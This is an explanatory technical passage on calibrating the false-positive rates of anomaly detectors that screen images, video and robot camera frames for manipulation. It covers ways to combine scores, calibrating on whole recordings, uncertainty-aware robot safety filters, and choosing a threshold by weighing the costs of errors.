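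In the classic paper on this problem, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a computer system that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.001%, a detector that caught all 20 would also raise about 10 false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do more than the detection rate does.

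A filter can still be useful when nearly all of its alarms are false. At the 5% setting, about 950,000 images pass and 10 of them are manipulated, or one in 95,000, compared with one in 10,000 without the filter. But the number of alarms doesn't show whether an attack is under way, because the number of clean images blocked varies by chance from day to day with a standard deviation of about 220, more than twice the 90 attacks caught.

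### Using reconstruction error and CLIP distance together

Reconstruction error and CLIP distance miss different images, so an operator may want to block an image if either score is too high. The joint false-positive rate is the sum of the two rates minus the share of clean images that exceed both thresholds. If each detector blocks 5% of clean images, the joint rate is 5% when they block the same ones and 10% when they never block the same one. If their false positives are independent, it is $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. Blocking only when both scores are too high lowers the rate to 0.25% under independence, but lets through any attack that raises only one score.

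The simplest way to keep the total false-positive rate from exceeding 5% is to split the 5% between the two detectors, for instance 2.5% each, or 4% and 1%. This works however their scores are related.

A second way is to put both scores on a common scale and calibrate the larger one:

$$s(x) = \max\left(\frac{s_1(x)-m_1}{\sigma_1},\ \frac{s_2(x)-m_2}{\sigma_2}\right).$$

The means $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from clean images outside the calibration set. The operator then applies the conformal rule to $s$ as to any other score. This uses the whole false-positive budget even when the detectors flag some of the same clean images. If the two scores are normal with a correlation of 0.5, each detector can block about 2.8% of clean images instead of 2.5%. However, a score with a long upper tail will cause most of the false positives. Using ranks among clean images instead of standard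 deviations avoids this.

The third way uses **conformal p-values**. The p-value of a new image is its rank among the calibration images, written as a share:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images with } s_j \ge s_j(x)}{n+1} .$$

If 29 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.03. Several rules can turn two p-values into one decision. Bonferroni's rule splits the 5% false-positive budget equally between the two scores and blocks the image if either p-value is at most 0.025. Simes's rule also blocks it if both are at most 0.05. Fisher's rule multiplies the p-values and, for two independent scores, blocks the image if the product is at most 0.0087.

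| p-values | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.90 | block | block | pass |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | pass | block | block |
| 0.08 and 0.08 | pass | pass | block |

Fisher's rule combines weak evidence from two scores by multiplying their p-values, but its cut-off assumes the scores are independent, and two scores of the same image rarely are. If the two p-values were always equal, a rule meant to block 5% of clean images would block 9.3%. Treating the product as a new score and setting its threshold on fresh clean images corrects this. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, do this for any combined score, using a slightly stricter cut-off so that the false-positive limit holds with a chosen probability for the calibration set at hand.

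*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) instead tightens Simes's rule so that it holds under any dependence between the scores. For two scores and a 5% target, the filter blocks if one p-value is at most 0.017 or both are at most 0.033. These thresholds are then lowered further so that the guarantee holds for one particular calibration set. With only two scores, the split budget is simpler and often less strict.

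Magesh and colleagues also show why adding up the scores can fail. If an unfamiliar image raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, the sum doesn't change. These detection rates, calculated for two independent normal scores and a total false-positive rate of 5%, compare the sum with the split budget:

| Change in the two scores, in standard deviations | Sum | Split budget |
|---|---|---|
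| +1 and +1 | 41% | 31% |
| +3 and 0 | 68% | 85% |
| +1 and −1 | 5% | 17% |

The case in the last row is a real risk for this pair of detectors, because a plain picture of an unfamiliar subject can have a large CLIP distance and an unusually small reconstruction error.

In their experiments, Magesh and colleagues combined 11 scores taken from the layers or output of an image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a false-positive rate of 10%, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in four unfamiliar collections. Three single scores detected 82.8% to 91.0%, 92.3% to 96.0% and 73.2% to 81.2%. The combination's main advantage was consistency. On a second classifier, one single score detected 96.9% of one collection but only 42.4% of another, while the combination stayed above 94%.

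Reehorst and Schniter compared the rules using 24 scores. At a 5% false-alarm rate with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average detection rate was 79.2% for Bonferroni, 80.1% for Simes and 86.2% for Fisher. Bonferroni had the lowest rate because it uses only the smallest of the 24 p-values. Its cautious guarantee wasn't the cause, since they set every rule's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on the test images. Their own rule also averaged 86.2%. It squares the evidence from scores that make the image look unfamiliar and gives little weight to the rest, so one very ordinary score can't cancel a very unusual one.

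More scores didn't always help. In a harder test, where the unfamiliar images were a tenth class left out of CIFAR-10, the 24 scores caught 75.2% at a 25% false-positive rate, while four of them alone caught 80.3%. Adding a second detector can also reduce the share caught. Suppose CLIP distance has an AUROC of 0.95 against some attack and reconstruction error is no better than chance. By the equal-spread formula, CLIP distance alone catches 75% at a 5% false-positive rate, but the two detectors together catch 65% if that 5% is split evenly between them.

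Neither paper tested reconstruction error and CLIP distance together, and both used ordinary photographs rather than manipulated images as their unfamiliar images. The operator therefore has to measure whether using both detectors catches more manipulated images than using the better one alone.

### From single frames to whole recordings

A video filter applies its threshold many times per clip. At a false-positive rate of 1% per frame, a clean clip of 600 frames (20 seconds at 30 frames a second) produces six false alarms on average. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{600}$, or 99.8%. To keep that chance at 5%, the per-frame rate would have to be about 0.0085%.

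Neighbouring frames in real video are nearly identical, so if a hedge in the background triggers an alarm in one frame, it probably triggers one in the next. The average is still six flagged frames per clip, but they are concentrated in fewer clips. If false alarms came in runs of 60 frames, there would be one run for every ten clips, so only about 10% of clips would contain a false alarm. The per-frame rate is therefore a poor guide to how many recordings the filter interrupts.

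To control the share of clean recordings that are flagged, the operator can calibrate on whole recordings. Each clean recording gets a single score, the highest of its frame scores, and the conformal rule sets the threshold from those scores. A thousand recordings count as 1,000 calibration examples, even if they contain 600,000 frames. Frames from one recording shouldn't be split between training and calibration, since the calibration frames would then be near-copies of the training frames. The calibration recordings also need to be about as long as those in use, because a longer recording has more chances to exceed the threshold.

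Robotics researchers often count errors per run. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) define a robot monitor's false-positive rate as the share of successful runs in which it raises any alarm. They weigh this rate against the average time the monitor takes to detect a failure. That average leaves out failures the monitor never detects, so a monitor that catches only the obvious ones can look fast.

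Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms, but by much less than it would if frames were independent. With independent frames and a 1% false-positive rate, requiring three in a row would cut the share of clean clips with a false alarm from 99.8% to about 0.06%. If each flagged frame instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the rule cuts that share only from about 46% to about 39%. The rule works well when false alarms come from isolated glitches, but it does little when a lasting change in the scene causes them.

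Requiring three flagged frames in a row delays the alarm and misses some attacks. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.07 seconds at 30 frames a second, but two seconds at one frame a second. A manipulation that appears in a single frame never triggers the alarm. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each manipulated frame, it catches three in a row only 12.5% of the time when the attack lasts three frames, and about 91% of the time when it lasts 30.

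*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes another case in which the rule fails. Its monitor uses brightness and texture to detect tampering with surveillance cameras. One test measures the jump in brightness from one frame to the next. A sudden change to a new, stable view produces only one jump, so a rule that requires several in a row would miss it. The monitor instead sends one notification per episode, and an episode ends when a clean frame returns. This spares the operator hundreds of messages about one covered lens, but it doesn't change the share of clean recordings with a false alarm. The monitor also stops updating the clean reference during an alarm, so that the reference doesn't gradually adapt to a covered lens.

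### Filters that steer a robot

A robot's filter can respond to an unfamiliar situation by choosing a different action before anything goes wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a vector and predicts how that vector changes after each action. Several small networks make the same prediction, and the anomaly score $u$ measures how much they disagree. This score differs from reconstruction error and CLIP distance, but the same conformal rule sets its threshold $\epsilon$.

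The score covers the action as well as the image because a world model often predicts a familiar outcome when it has no relevant training data. In a simulation with a small car, the training recordings never showed the car entering a forbidden area. When the researchers used the model to predict that manoeuvre, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A detector that scored only the predicted state would not have flagged the error.

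Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole recordings, but less strictly than if they used each recording's highest frame score. For each recording, they find the score that only a small share of its steps exceeds, then apply the conformal rule to those scores. If both shares are 5%, at least 95% of new recordings of the familiar kind have no more than 5% of their steps above the threshold, which still allows 30 flagged steps in a recording of 600. Because such steps are rare in familiar recordings, they infer that a step above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD", but this overlooks the base rate. If 1% of all steps are unfamiliar and the filter flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only 15% of the flagged steps are unfamiliar.

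The filter then treats unfamiliar states as failures. Each state $z$ has a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a known failure or if $u$ is above $\epsilon$. Its value is the worst margin on the best available route:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{\text{action}} V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the next state. A negative value means that no sequence of actions avoids failure. When the robot's controller proposes an action that would bring the value close to zero, the filter replaces it with the safest one it can find.

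In the car simulation, the filter's error rates depended heavily on the threshold. With the calibrated threshold, the filter wrongly rated 7% of safe states as unsafe and recognised 95% of the unsafe ones. A looser threshold reduced false alarms to 2%, but the filter then recognised only 43% of unsafe states. With a stricter threshold, false alarms rose to 15% and the filter recognised 96% of unsafe states.

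In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. These are the results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
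| The same, with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter in the last row had the fewest failures, but it intervened so often that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. In a Jenga test with a real robot, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled the tower. The filter that avoids unfamiliar states led to fewer collapses than the one based only on past failures.

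The conformal guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar steps, not the safety of the whole robot. Seo and colleagues also assume the robot starts in a familiar state and no visual distractions appear, so their experiments don't show how the filter would respond to a manipulated camera image.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a method closer to CLIP distance. As their robot reaches for a door handle, a detector scores each wrist-camera image by its distance to the nearest of 3,700 normal images. It measures distance between features from an image network trained without labels, using a method called DINO. On 467 test frames, 96 of them anomalous, precision was 73.8% and the detection rate 82.3%. These figures imply that the detector caught 79 anomalous frames and flagged 28 of the 371 normal ones, a false-positive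 rate of about 7.5%.

The precision looks good because a fifth of the test frames were anomalous. If only one frame in 1,000 were, the same detector would have a precision of about 1%. The researchers also chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on labelled frames with the same share of anomalies. If anomalies were rarer, the best threshold would be higher. At the measured speed of 15 frames a second, a 7.5% false-positive rate means about one false alarm per second on average. Blur from the robot's own motion caused many of the false alarms, so they probably came in bursts.

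The robot could tolerate this because an alarm didn't end the task. The robot first paused for four or five seconds, then moved its arm slightly, and finally restarted from a position that had worked before. In 20 trials with obstructions and other disturbances, the robot succeeded in 75% with the detector and in none without it. In a second task, putting an object in a bowl, success rose from 48% to 60%, a difference of only three runs out of 25.

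### Choosing the target rate by cost

An operator can choose the target by comparing the cost of a false alarm, $c_F$, with that of a missed attack, $c_M$. The average cost per image is

$$(1-\pi)\,a\,c_F + \pi\,(1-D)\,c_M .$$

Lowering the threshold pays as long as the detection rate rises by more than $\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_F}{\pi\,c_M}$ times the increase in the false-positive rate. The table applies this to a score with an AUROC of 0.95 under the equal-spread formula. One image in 10,000 is manipulated, a missed attack costs 1,000 units, and the costs of a false alarm are invented:

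| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Best false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slower automatic check | 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| Refusing the image | 1 | 1.6% | 57% |
| Stopping a machine | 100 | 0.002% | 4% |

The two costs affect the best false-positive rate only through their ratio. If an attack on the machine could cause a crash that costs 100,000 units, the best rate for stopping the machine is again 1.6%. The share of attacks matters just as much. Ten times as many attacks would raise the best rate for refusals to 12%. Operators rarely know that share, so the calculation gives them an order of magnitude at best.

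Even refusals that cause little inconvenience add up for regular users. Someone who sends 20 clean images a day through a filter with a 5% false-positive rate has a 64% chance of at least one refusal each day, if refusals occur at random.

When people review the flagged images, the number of reviewers often determines which false-positive rate is practical. At 30 seconds per image, one person can check 960 images in an eight-hour shift, roughly the number of alarms at the 0.1% setting. The 5% setting would need 52 people, each of whom would see fewer than two real attacks per shift. Review also takes up users' time if they have to wait for the decision.

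For a machine, limiting false stops per hour or per shift is more useful than limiting them per frame. A camera running at 15 frames a second produces 432,000 frames in an eight-hour shift, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 432 wrongly flagged frames. Testing such a limit takes many hours of clean video. The monitor that Ma and colleagues built raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage known to be free of tampering, but if false alarms occur at random, that result is consistent with up to about eight a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a day, the operator would need about three days of clean video with no false alarms.
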